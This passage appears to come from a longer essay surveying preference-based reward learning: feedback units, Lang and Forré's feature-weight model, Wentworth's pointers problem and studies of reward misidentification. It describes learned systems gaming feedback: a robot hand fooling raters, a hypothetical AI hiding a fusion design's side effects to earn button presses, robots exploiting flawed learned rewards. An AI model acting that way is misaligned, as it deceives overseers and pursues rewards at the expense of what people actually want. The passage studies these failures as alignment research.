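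When language models are trained on feedback, each whole answer ordinarily gets one score. Researchers have since tried smaller units. Process reward models, which came out of work on mathematics in 2022 and 2023, score each step of a solution, and people typically label every step to train them. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (2023) let raters set the boundaries themselves by marking the faulty stretches of an answer and naming the kind of fault in each. The smallest of these units is the token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at one time, and some reward models score every token.

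Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, compared several units. They argue that a token is often too small to mean anything, and that most kinds of writing have no clear standard for judging a single step. Their unit is a segment of up to about twenty tokens. A new segment begins where a language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, is high. After "once in a blue", the word "moon" is nearly certain, so it stays in the same segment.

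Raters compare whole answers and never judge individual segments. The reward model scores the segments, and the training program averages those scores for each answer and puts the two averages into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the program summed the scores instead, the system could raise an answer's score by padding it. Adding a segment that scores 1 to an answer with two segments that score 2 each would raise the sum from 4 to 5 but lower the average from 2 to 1.67. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, and they describe the choice as an inductive bias.

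They then trained language models with each unit and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the outputs on two tests. The figures are percentages of contests won, corrected for length on AlpacaEval.

| Unit that gets a score | Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 18.89 | 25.1 | 16.31 | 10.4 |
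| Whole answer | 27.05 | 31.3 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 25.11 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |

Feedback on segments gave the best results in every comparison, though these results come from the people who invented the method. On Arena-Hard, feedback on tokens worked clearly better than feedback on whole answers with one model but worse with the other, so smaller units are not always better. Every unit in the table improved on the starting model, which suggests that learning does not depend on finding the right unit.

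A reward model can rank complete answers well enough and still score their parts poorly. In a further experiment, the researchers used the reward model they had trained on whole answers to score segments. The resulting system had a win rate of 14.39% on AlpacaEval, lower than before any of this training.

Gains from a finer unit can also be small. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) describes systems that find a document by producing its identifier token by token. It reports that rewarding each token, instead of the whole identifier, raised the share of searches that ranked the right document first from 39.10% to 39.60% on one test and from 48.80% to 50.02% on another. The program had the right identifier in advance, so no person had to judge individual tokens. For ordinary answers, *S2T-RLHF* (2026) rejects the search for a single best unit.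 It divides an answer's score among the sentences first and then among the tokens in each sentence, on the grounds that sentences carry the logic and tokens the precise wording.

### Where one step ends

Process reward models need steps, but a chain of reasoning doesn't always have obvious ones. *PDCR* (2026) calls the division into steps a prerequisite for this kind of reward, but that requirement doesn't determine where the divisions should go. According to *TRACES* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what a reasoning step is.

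Most methods that give feedback on individual reasoning steps split the text at every blank line, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) observes. This rule is easy to apply, but a model that rarely leaves blank lines will produce very long steps. Other methods make the model mark its own steps. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) has it write numbered headings, because the boundaries in continuous derivations are hard to determine. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also withholds all step rewards from an answer without valid markers. The model then places the boundaries between steps that the designer has required, in a format the designer has chosen.

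A third approach cuts where the model is uncertain, as Yin and colleagues do. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at the highest peaks in entropy, keeping them a minimum distance apart, and a process reward model scores each piece. This approach comes closest to letting the learner find its own units, but the designer still chooses the number of peaks and the minimum distance in *PRPO*, and the level of uncertainty that triggers a cut in Yin and colleagues' method. The learner contributes a sense of which words belong together, which it learned from text. People's preferences don't move the boundaries in either method. *TRACES* reports that cutting by entropy often separates equations that belong to one step.

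How much the rule for dividing behaviour matters seems to depend on the task. *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a teacher model redrafts stretches of a student model's reasoning, and tests four rules for where a stretch ends. Ending at line breaks did almost as well as ending at full stops on one programming test, but worse on another. Stretches of a fixed 2,048 tokens showed the same pattern on two mathematics tests. Ending at commas can separate an operation from the reason for it.

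*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses in theory how the number of segments affects learning. It divides each episode of behaviour into m equal segments and assumes that a person gives each one a thumbs up or down. Its bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor exp(T/(2m)), where T is the largest total reward an episode could earn. If T is 10, the factor is about 148 for one segment and about 2.7 for five. More segments help because a long stretch of behaviour almost always gets a thumbs up if it is decent and a thumbs down if it is bad, so the rating seldom shows whether any one action helped. If the person instead reports each segment's total reward as a number, adding segments makes little difference.

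*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can put the cuts anywhere and change them from episode to episode. In the paper's analysis of thumbs up or down feedback, cuts that depend on the features of the behaviour bring no substantial benefit, and equal segments give the best bound. The result concerns a theoretical guarantee, so a better analysis might still find an advantage. It also leaves out the raters, who may find some segments much easier to judge than others. The learner knows all its features from the start, so the theory varies where the cuts fall but keeps the categories fixed.

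### Cutting where a relation changes

In *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance*, Zhang, Bansal and colleagues cut robot behaviour at meaningful moments to make it easier for people to judge. They argue that people tire of long trajectories, and that random clips of a second or two may contain nothing worth comparing. They describe each moment with a scene graph, which lists the objects present and the relations between them as a row of yes-or-no entries. One entry might record whether the gripper is holding the ball, and another whether the ball is inside the hoop. Whenever an entry changes, one segment ends and the next begins.

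The program also uses the graph to choose which segments people compare. It looks for two that differ in a single entry, such as whether the ball is in the gripper. A developer could use the same kind of controlled comparison to find out whether the rater of the painkiller answers cared about correctness or length.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, with a program standing in for the person. They measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their method scored about 0.8 or better in all three tasks, higher than comparing whole trajectories or random fragments of the same average length. A version that used the same cuts but compared segments with identical entries came second, so both the cuts and the pairing helped. The method also did best in two tasks with a real robot and six people per task. The researchers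 left whole trajectories out of those two tasks because comparing them took too long.

This method supports the strong requirement more than the others do, because its units come from categories that somebody wrote down first. The researchers acknowledge two limitations: experts have to define the graph, and different trainers probably divide the scene differently. The experiment shows that a system can learn more from the same feedback when it has a list of relations, but not that feedback is useless without one, since the hopping robot learned its backflips from clips made without such a list.

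### Why a unit does not supply a category

Feedback must be attached to some unit of behaviour, but no particular unit is required. Systems have learned from feedback on clips and on whole answers, and Yin and colleagues' reward model scores pieces of text that no rater judged separately. *SP3O* (2026) shows mathematically that, under mild assumptions, comparisons of segments change a system's behaviour in the same direction as comparisons of whole trajectories, and only the size of the change differs. A fixed unit is convenient, but a badly chosen one can waste a great deal of human effort.

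Feedback on a smaller unit can also leave it unclear what the person liked. Suppose the rater of the painkiller answers marks only the sentence that states the daily limit. The learner can then rule out the courteous opening and the source, which are in other sentences. But the marked sentence is correct, exact, plainly worded and cautious, and the rater may have liked any one of these properties or any combination of them. That leaves 15 possible readings, as many as for the whole answer. Even if the rater marks only the number, the approval could be for a number that is right or for one that is low. A learner that concludes the number should be low will make mistakes about medicines that people need in larger doses.

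Feedback on small units also cannot capture some properties of a whole answer. If the second sentence contradicts the ninth, a rater who judges sentences one at a time has nowhere to record the problem, because it is not in either sentence alone. The rater also cannot record that an answer is too long if every sentence in it is good.

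## Writing a judgement as features and weights

Lang and Forré describe a person's judgement with a formula that can include properties of a whole answer, such as its consistency or length. The formula also separates the person's categories from their evaluations, so one can ask what a learner must know about each before feedback is of any use.

### The formula

Lang and Forré start with a finite set of features, Ω. A person's ontology, λ, gives every trajectory ξ a list of feature strengths, one number for how far each feature is present. The person's reward object, R, gives every feature a value, positive if the person likes it and negative if they dislike it. To find the worth of a trajectory, multiply each strength by the value of its feature and add up the results:

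G(ξ) = λ₁(ξ)R₁ + λ₂(ξ)R₂ + … = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

Mathematicians call this sum an inner product, and engineers usually call the values in R weights. Suppose the person judging answers about a painkiller gives length a weight of 0 and accuracy a weight of 3. An answer with a length of 2 and an accuracy of 1 is then worth 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. Length and accuracy are categories in the ontology, and the weights record how the person evaluates them.

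The strengths are facts about the trajectory, and the person may be unable to work them out. If the trajectory is an attempted proof, one feature might be its correctness, which has a value even if nobody can check it.

The formula is so general that using it requires very few assumptions. An ordinary reward function fits it if every transition (a situation, an action and the situation that follows) is treated as a separate feature. The strength of a transition is then the number of times it occurs, with later occurrences counting for less if the designer discounts the future. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a transition that occurs at the first and third steps has a strength of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The weight of a transition is its reward, so the formula gives the usual total reward. These features don't group transitions together, so learning the weight of one gives the learner no information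 about the others.

At the other extreme, the list could have just one feature, "goodness", with a weight of 1. Lang and Forré point out that this trivial model always fits. It is also useless, because anyone who knew how much goodness each trajectory contained would already know the scores that the feedback was meant to reveal. They want an ontology that is easier to know than the scores and that makes the scores easy to work out from the feedback. Since both extremes fit the formula, being able to write a learner's scores as features and weights is no evidence that the learner needed categories to learn them.

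### Feedback fixes the product, not the factors

Even between the extremes, feedback cannot single out one list of features. Write f for the feature strengths of an answer and w for the weights. Let M be any invertible matrix, which is a way of mixing the numbers in a list that can be undone. Now replace the features with Mᵀf and the weights with M⁻¹w:

(Mᵀf) · (M⁻¹w) = fᵀMM⁻¹w = f · w

The mixing in the features cancels the unmixing in the weights, so every answer keeps its score. For example, someone could replace "accuracy" with a combined feature, "length plus accuracy":

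| Features | Strengths for this answer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length; accuracy | 2; 1 | 0; 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Length; length plus accuracy | 2; 3 | −3; 3 | −6 + 9 = 3 |

The scores agree for every other answer too, because −3 × length + 3 × (length + accuracy) equals 3 × accuracy. More ratings would therefore not distinguish the two descriptions, and neither would comparisons, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the scores.

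The choice of description often doesn't matter. Developers who only want to rank answers or train a system towards higher scores can use either one. The choice is then like Quine's between rabbits and rabbit stages.

The choice of description does matter to a developer who wants to change one weight. Suppose she sets the weight on length to 0 so that length won't affect the score. In the first description this changes nothing. In the second, the score becomes 3 × (length + accuracy), so the answer's score rises from 3 to 9 and the system now gets three points for every extra unit of length. She could also misread the second description before changing anything, because a weight of −3 on length seems to show that the person dislikes long answers, when the person is actually indifferent to length.

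The difference can also matter in new situations. Suppose the developers use the reward model on answers in another language, where its measure of length is twice what it should be but its other measures still work. The first description doesn't use length, so it still gives the answer 3 points. The second gives it −3 × 4 + 3 × 3 = −3, because its two features no longer cancel.

Finally, the list of features affects what a learner concludes from a small amount of feedback. Suppose a learner explains ratings with as few features as it can, and its only rating is 3 points for the answer above. With the first list, it could conclude that the score is 3 × accuracy. With the second, no single feature measures accuracy alone, but the learner could conclude that the score is the combined feature with a weight of 1. A wrong answer with a length of 10 would get no points under the first conclusion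 and 10 under the second. The list therefore acts as an inductive bias, even though both lists can express the same scores. This supports choosing features carefully more than it supports the strong requirement, because the learner learns something from the rating with either list.

### When the rater is mistaken about what happened

So far the person has judged the features that were really there. The people who watched the robot hand were judging a grasp that never took place. Lang and Forré handle this with a second function, the feature belief function ε. It takes an observation o, such as a video, and returns the strengths that the person believes the features have. The person's feedback is then:

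G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

The weights are the same as before, but they apply to the feature strengths the viewer believes are present instead of the true ones. Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand in front of the ball". To use made-up numbers, in the first video "ball grasped" has a true strength of 0 and "hand in front of the ball" has a true strength of 1, but the viewer believes the reverse and awards 5 points. A learner that matched those points with the true strengths would give "hand in front of the ball" a weight of 5, and the robot would learn to hold its hand in front of the camera. A learner that used the viewer's beliefs would give the weight of 5 to "ball grasped".

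The other weight is still unknown, because the viewer did not believe that the hand was merely in front of the ball. If a second video, taken from the side, makes the hand's position obvious and the viewer gives that video 0 points, the weight must be 0. The learner can then infer that the first trajectory also deserved 0, even though the viewer gave it 5 and never corrected that score.

The general result follows the same reasoning. Suppose R is the person's true list of weights and R′ is another list that fits all the feedback. Their difference, R′ − R, must then contribute nothing to any observation the person judged. It may still change the scores of trajectories, and the set of all such changes is what Lang and Forré call the ambiguity. They prove that it equals

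Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

E turns weights into feedback, and its kernel, ker(E), contains every change of weights that does not affect the feedback. V is the set of weights considered possible in advance, and Λ turns the part of ker(E) that lies in V into scores for trajectories. When the ambiguity is zero, the feedback determines the score of every trajectory, and Lang and Forré call the model of the person complete.

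One of their theorems gives a condition for this. It is enough that the true strengths of every possible trajectory can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the strengths that the person believed they saw:

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) ε(o), summed over the observations o

The same multipliers Z then turn the person's feedback into the true score, G(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) G_O(o). The condition is also necessary if nothing is known in advance about the weights. The person can be wrong about any particular video, but their beliefs across all the videos must be varied enough to cover everything that can happen.

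Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child, Alice, who rates four stories. They suppose everyone knows which four features matter to children and how strongly each story has them.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

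In story 2, the weights for non-linear telling and moral lessons add up to 1. In story 4, three times the weight for non-linear telling plus twice the weight for moral lessons equals 4, so non-linear telling has a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. Story 1 then gives rule-breaking a weight of −2, and story 3 gives scariness a weight of 1. Four ratings are enough to predict what Alice will think of any story, whereas a learner that started without the features would need many more.

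Knowing something about the weights can replace some of the feedback. Without story 3, the ratings don't determine the weight for scariness. But if the learner already knows that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, it can work out that the weight is 1 without showing Alice anything scary.

In another example, a rater judges four pieces of code, and the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the rater misses it and so believes that none of the four has one. The feedback then fits any weight for vulnerabilities, even a positive one, so a learner could end up rewarding them. If the rater also judges a fifth piece and spots the vulnerability in it, the ambiguity disappears. The rater's mistake about the earlier piece then does no harm, as long as the learner knows that the rater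 missed that vulnerability.

The calculation needs the list of features, their true strengths and the rater's mistaken beliefs before it can use any rating. If this calculation were the only way to learn from feedback, there would be good reason to accept the strong requirement.

### A different list that does the same work

Lang and Forré relax the demand themselves, since nobody has a complete list of the features that people think in. They ask when a learner can use its own features λ′ and its own stand-in for the person's beliefs, ε′. Their answer is that the learner's model must cover the person's. This means that for every list of weights R the person might have, some list R′ on the learner's features gives the same scores and the same feedback:

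⟨λ′(ξ), R′⟩ = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ for every trajectory ξ

⟨ε′(o), R′⟩ = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ for every observation o

They prove that if the learner's model covers the person's and is also complete, any weights that fit the feedback will give every trajectory its true score. The learner doesn't need to identify the person's own features. However, a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the person's own, so a learner with a longer list of features may need more varied feedback, or more knowledge about which weights are possible.

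Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The hand and button can be arranged in 16 ways, and a person wants the hand to press when it is on the button. The person watches from below, can't see which row anything is in and doesn't care which way round the scene is, so they distinguish only three arrangements: the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally across from it. The learner distinguishes all 16. Both know that only pressing can earn a reward, so there are three weights to find if the features are the person's arrangements and 16 if they are the learner's.

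If the learner assumes that mirror images and rotations of a scene have the same reward, its model covers the person's model and has no ambiguity. Without that assumption, its model still covers the person's, but the learner could add a point for pressing in one arrangement and subtract a point for pressing in its mirror image. The two arrangements look identical from below, so no feedback from this person would reveal the mistake. The learner can succeed without sharing the person's three categories, but it needs an inductive bias towards treating mirror images alike.

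Another theorem connects covering with translation. The learner's model covers the person's if there is a linear function Ψ, meaning one that only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, that turns the learner's strengths into the person's:

Ψ(λ′(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε′(o)) = ε(o)

The earlier example contains such a translation. A learner that records length and the sum of length and accuracy can recover accuracy by subtracting the first number from the second. The person's weights of 0 and 3 then become −3 and 3 on the learner's features, as in the table. A learner that recorded only the sum could not recover accuracy, however much feedback it received on its weights. Lang and Forré leave nonlinear translations to future work, so the theorem does not cover cases where, for example, a person's feature is the product of two of the learner's.

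The translation only has to exist, even if nobody writes it down, so the theorem doesn't support the strong requirement of an explicit list. But when feedback adjusts only the weights, the learner needs more than a preference for some generalisations over others. Its representation must already contain the distinctions the person cares about, in a form that addition and multiplication can recover.

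### Using a foundation model as the ontology

Lang and Forré suggest that such a representation might come from a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad range of data, which developers then adapt to particular tasks. Without the part that produces its output, the model turns any text or recording into a long list of internal numbers, which they propose to use as the features λ′. They cite research that finds human concepts in such numbers using linear methods, including sparse autoencoders, which extract readable features. The model would have to be very capable, since it can't represent whether a proof is correct if it can't determine that.

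The person's beliefs are harder to imitate, and Lang and Forré call this part the most speculative. They have three ideas:

- Give the same model only what the person saw. This should work if the person's mistakes come entirely from missing information, such as a bad camera angle, and not from a lack of skill.
- Tell the model to think about the input as a typical human evaluator would, or train it further to do so. A model can imitate people in what it writes, but it is unclear whether its internal numbers change to match.
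- Use an earlier version of the model from partway through its training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the person.

The program would then fit one weight to each internal number in the imitation of the person's beliefs, so that the weighted numbers predict the person's feedback. To score a new trajectory, it would apply the same weights to the numbers the full model produces from all the information. In the robot hand example, the reward model would use only the video while learning from people's approval, and would use the hand's actual position afterwards.

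In that simplest case, the method is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model sees no more than the rater does while it is learning. This change is easy enough to try, but Lang and Forré did not test it or either of the other two ideas. They also warn of a gap in the theory, because the theorems assume that the person reports a score, while comparisons reveal scores only up to an added constant. The constant is harmless when the feature strengths add up to the same total for everything the person sees and everything the system does, but a foundation model's internal numbers usually don't add up this way.

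### Features that match nothing

This theory assumes that each of the person's features has a true strength in every trajectory. The ball is either in the hand or not, and the problem is that the viewer is wrong about which. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) asks what happens when that assumption fails. His example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. They want this to be true, not just to believe it, and a system that tried to help them would have nothing in the world to act on.

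He describes the difficulty for an ideal reasoner, to rule out human irrationality as the cause. The reasoner models the world as a set of variables and picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. Most of the variables X are latent, meaning that the reasoner infers them rather than observing them. People likewise care about trees and other people's happiness, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They want the latent variables to actually have certain values, not just to believe that they do. But those variables belong to the person's model, and they may not correspond to anything in the world or in a learner's model. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, they correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

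The values can even concern things the person never thinks about. A person can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it, because choosing between two actions only requires considering what the actions change.

In Wentworth's main example, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking them to rank these. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. Most snapshots of it look ordinary, so the person ranks it about as high as a similar world without the genocide. Occasionally a snapshot shows a mass grave, usually in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The AI concludes that the person objects to mass graves in the news and would prefer a genocide to go unreported.

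This is the same problem as the unnoticed vulnerability, with far worse consequences. The person gives feedback based on what they believe, and the learner attributes it to something else. Lang and Forré's method would help if the AI knew what the person had failed to notice, and if the person sometimes did notice a genocide. But the method would also need "genocide" to have a definite strength in each of the AI's possible worlds, and Wentworth thinks we don't yet know how to guarantee that.

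Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would not solve the problem. People don't have time to predict everything an action will lead to, and even if they did, their picture of the world might be too inaccurate. Some actions may not fit their picture at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted the picture held by someone who lived before modern science.

Watching what the person does wouldn't be enough either, as Wentworth argues in a comment on his own post. The person's utility depends on latent variables. Averaging it over those variables, given what the person observes and does, produces a new utility function that depends only on observations and actions, and anyone who maximised it would make exactly the same choices. So choices alone can't distinguish someone who cares whether a friend is happy from someone who cares only about signs that the friend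 is happy. As with features and weights, two different descriptions of what a person values fit all the evidence, but here the difference matters a great deal to the person.

Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different picture of the world would notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one. He expects many human concepts to correspond to patterns like this, which a good learner would find for itself. If he is right, a linear translation, or something like it, will often exist, though the example of ghosts shows that sometimes it won't.

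### Whose model to use

Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who agreed with Wentworth's description of the problem but proposed a different approach. Demski doubts that anyone should impose a general method for matching one model to another, because the right way to translate a person's values depends partly on what that person wants. He thinks an AI should learn the person's prior (their starting beliefs) along with their values.

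An AI that has a person's values exactly right may still make plans that the person has good reason to reject if it holds beliefs the person doesn't trust, such as that the moon is made of blue cheese. Demski thinks nothing is lost by starting the AI from the person's prior, because if the person trusts the AI's way of forming beliefs, the AI would come to trust it too. Since people's beliefs are often terrible, he wants the AI to use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not the one that someone could extract from their behaviour. People have some experience of discovering that something they valued doesn't exist, and an AI could learn how they think such discoveries should be handled.

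Wentworth accepts that an ideal solution would need something like this, but still thinks a general method for matching models probably exists. He would settle for one that reports an error rather than a wrong match when given a concept like "ghost".

In a review published with *The Pointers Problem*, the reviewer calls the question important but not very new and compares it to de Blanc's "ontological crisis", in which an agent changes its picture of the world and has to work out what its goals now mean. The reviewer's main criticism is that Wentworth gives the person a fixed model, although people learn. In the reviewer's alternative, the person starts with a loose basic picture of the world, and every more detailed hypothesis comes with a map back to it. The person can then value things in terms of the basic picture, whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. This leaves open how an AI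 would learn the basic picture from the person.

### Objections to the pointers problem

Some readers denied that people care about anything beyond their own estimates. On this view, I want my friend to be happy, and not just to seem happy, because I would probably find out the truth one day and be upset. Wentworth has an example that counts against this. If you paid for your name to go on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system, and someone removed the plaque just before launch, you would never find out, but you would still have wanted them not to. The example is persuasive for people who share that reaction, though it can't prove that everyone's values are like this.

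Others thought the ghosts were harmless, because people already waste some effort on things that don't exist, and an AI that did the same would do no more damage. Demski replied with a harder case, a culture that justifies almost everything it does as a way of making its ancestors happy and believes the ancestors can still be pleased. If the AI's model of the world contains no such ancestors, nearly all of that culture's values refer to nothing in the model.

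A more basic objection is that people have no single set of values to point to. One can describe a person in many ways, some simple and some precise, just as one can approximate pi by 22/7 or 355/113, and no approximation is the true one. Wentworth answered with the example of a robot into which he has written a utility function. An observer could describe the robot's goals in several ways, depending on whether they looked at its circuits or its code. Even so, when Wentworth talks about the utility function he wrote, he means one definite thing. But somebody wrote the robot's utility function, and whether people have anything comparable is the point in dispute.

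The objection that later progress has strengthened most is that a capable AI will understand ordinary words. If it knows what people mean by "happiness", a person can point to happiness by using the word. Wentworth agreed that the AI might well have an internal variable that matches the person's concept, but said that this only makes a pointer possible. Suppose developers train an AI to make him press a button as often as possible, and he promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may understand perfectly that he wants a safe generator and still produce a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button. It had the concept of a safe generator before the feedback, but the feedback rewarded it for getting him to press the button.

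## Learning the categories from comparisons, or teaching them separately

Lang and Forré would take a learner's features from a foundation model. Without a foundation model, a learner can form its features from the same comparisons that teach it what the person values, or people can teach it the features first and let it learn the values afterwards. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on simulated robots and in small grid worlds.

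### One network and nothing but comparisons

The hopping robot learned its backflips from comparisons alone, so the approach can work. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how it fails in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

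For each task, the researchers took a robot that was already good at it and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. This gave them 324 recordings of varying quality. A program compared every pair using the task's real reward, which made 52,326 comparisons (324 × 323 / 2). A small neural network, starting from random weights, learned a reward from these comparisons, and the researchers then trained a new robot on that reward. The conditions were favourable, since the program made no errors and the network's inputs contained enough information to work out the real reward.

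| Task | Network's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of a robot trained on the learned reward | Success of a robot trained on the real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On every task, the network correctly predicted more than nine in ten held-out comparisons (those between recordings it never saw in training), yet the scratching robot almost never scratched the itch. The learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good, so poor training of the robot can't explain this. In Feeding, the learned reward gave 277 points to the robot trained on it and 124 to the robot trained on the real reward.

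Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts choices well but produces poor behaviour when a system optimises it. A common cause is causal confusion, where the learner relies on something that accompanies what the person values instead of on the thing itself. This is why the Reacher arm folded up and spun. Joint speed has no effect on the real reward, but it was slightly higher in the training recordings when the reward was high, so the learned reward increased slightly with speed. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the robot could spin far faster than anything in the recordings and receive a large learned reward for it.

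The researchers call inputs like joint speed distractor features. Results on Reacher improved almost in proportion to how many they removed. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the robot needed the misleading input.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

The misleading input in Feeding was the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. The real reward depends on the distance between them, which is never negative, but the network learned to reward a low signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

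If positions in front of the mouth count as positive, a spoon 2 cm in front is better than one 10 cm in front by both distance and signed difference. A spoon 8 cm behind the mouth is farther away than the one 2 cm in front, but its signed difference is −8, so the network scores it higher. Few if any recordings had a spoon there, because a robot that feeds someone successfully approaches from the front. The held-out recordings came from the same process, so they couldn't reveal the mistake either. The new robot searched for high scores, so it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

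Held-out accuracy therefore measures how well the network scores behaviour similar to the training behaviour, but optimisation leads the robot towards different behaviour. Tien and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between the learned reward and the real one, where 0 means they are equivalent. On the training recordings, a larger network was closer to the real reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233), but it was further away on the situations that the newly trained robots visited (0.707 against 0.598). In another test, some networks with 99.5% held-out accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

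Increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised success from about 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching.

The researchers also report that the approach did better with a simulated running robot. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward roughly agreed with the real one. That reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was already one of the network's inputs. Scratching is harder to recognise because the tool has to touch the right spot, far enough from the last contact, without pressing too hard. The network received all these quantities but failed to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input recording whether the robot had just scratched.

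This is good evidence that a ready-made category can help a great deal, but weaker evidence about learning categories in general, because whoever wrote the test for "scratched" had already specified much of the real reward.

### Choosing comparisons that separate the features

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study the same failure, which they call reward confusion, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They built six small grid worlds in which a misleading cue accompanies the goal. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. If the recordings show agents walking straight to the goal and stopping there, calm water predicts success. A learner may then reward calm water, which lets the agent earn points by standing still anywhere. In another world, the agent has to fetch a key, and the keys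 are mostly yellow during training but can be any colour in the test.

Their remedy changes which comparisons the person makes. The learner tracks the uncertainty in its weights and picks the recording whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most. The person then compares this recording with others until it has a place in a single ranking from best to worst. The ranking implies the results of many comparisons the person never made. Twenty recordings form 190 pairs, but sorting them takes at most 69 questions if each question halves the places where a new recording could go.

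In a world with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 with ordinary comparisons to 17.7 with this method. In an empty world it rose from 12.9 to 18.1. Every method did badly in a world where the agent had to find the right door. Each figure comes from only five runs, and the researchers say their statistical evidence is not particularly strong. Most of the gain came because the learner settled on the misleading feature in fewer runs. The method may also be sensitive to mistaken preferences, because one misplaced recording implies several wrong comparisons.

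This learner did better because it got more informative comparisons, though nobody gave it a list containing "at the goal" and "calm water". However, it chooses from a fixed collection of recordings, so it can't correct a confusion between the two features if they always occur together in that collection.

### Teaching the features first

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, trace such failures to a mismatch between what the person attends to and what the robot encodes. The person and the robot observe the same situation differently, as o_H and o_R. The person turns their observation into a representation φ_H(o_H) and judges that, but the robot interprets the judgement as though it were about its own representation, φ_R(o_R). The proposed measure of how well the two match is:

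alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

F is a linear translation from the robot's numbers into the person's, the same kind that Lang and Forré rely on. The sum adds the squared errors over all sequences of situations, using the best available F. The last term subtracts λ for every number in the robot's representation. If λ is 0.1, a robot that needs 23 numbers to recover the person's features exactly gets a score of −2.3, and one that needs only 3 gets −0.3. The term penalises extra numbers because irrelevant ones give the learner more chances to go wrong, as joint speed did in Reacher. Calculating the score would require the person's own features for every situation, so it is more useful as a standard than as something to compute.

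After reviewing over 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structure gives better alignment but always takes more human effort. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), Bobu and Peng propose directing that effort at teaching the robot features before it learns any task. To teach a feature, a person guides the robot from a situation where the feature is strong to one where it is absent, for example by moving a cup from directly above a laptop to the far side of the table. A network learns the feature from this movement, called a feature trace. People therefore don't have to label the feature's strength in many situations, which they do imprecisely. The person repeats the process for each feature they care about. The robot then uses these features to learn what the person wants from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons.

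If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that last stage only has to find a few weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses only pairs that differ in at most two features, so each answer is about one trade-off. Suppose path A keeps the cup 4 cm further from the laptop than path B but takes 2 seconds longer. Let w_d be the value of a centimetre and w_t the penalty for a second. If the person chooses A, then 4w_d > 2w_t, so a centimetre is worth more than half a second. If they would not wait 2 seconds for a single extra centimetre, then w_d < 2w_t. Together, these answers put the value of a centimetre between half a second and two seconds, and further comparisons can narrow the range.

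### Concepts that later users can reuse

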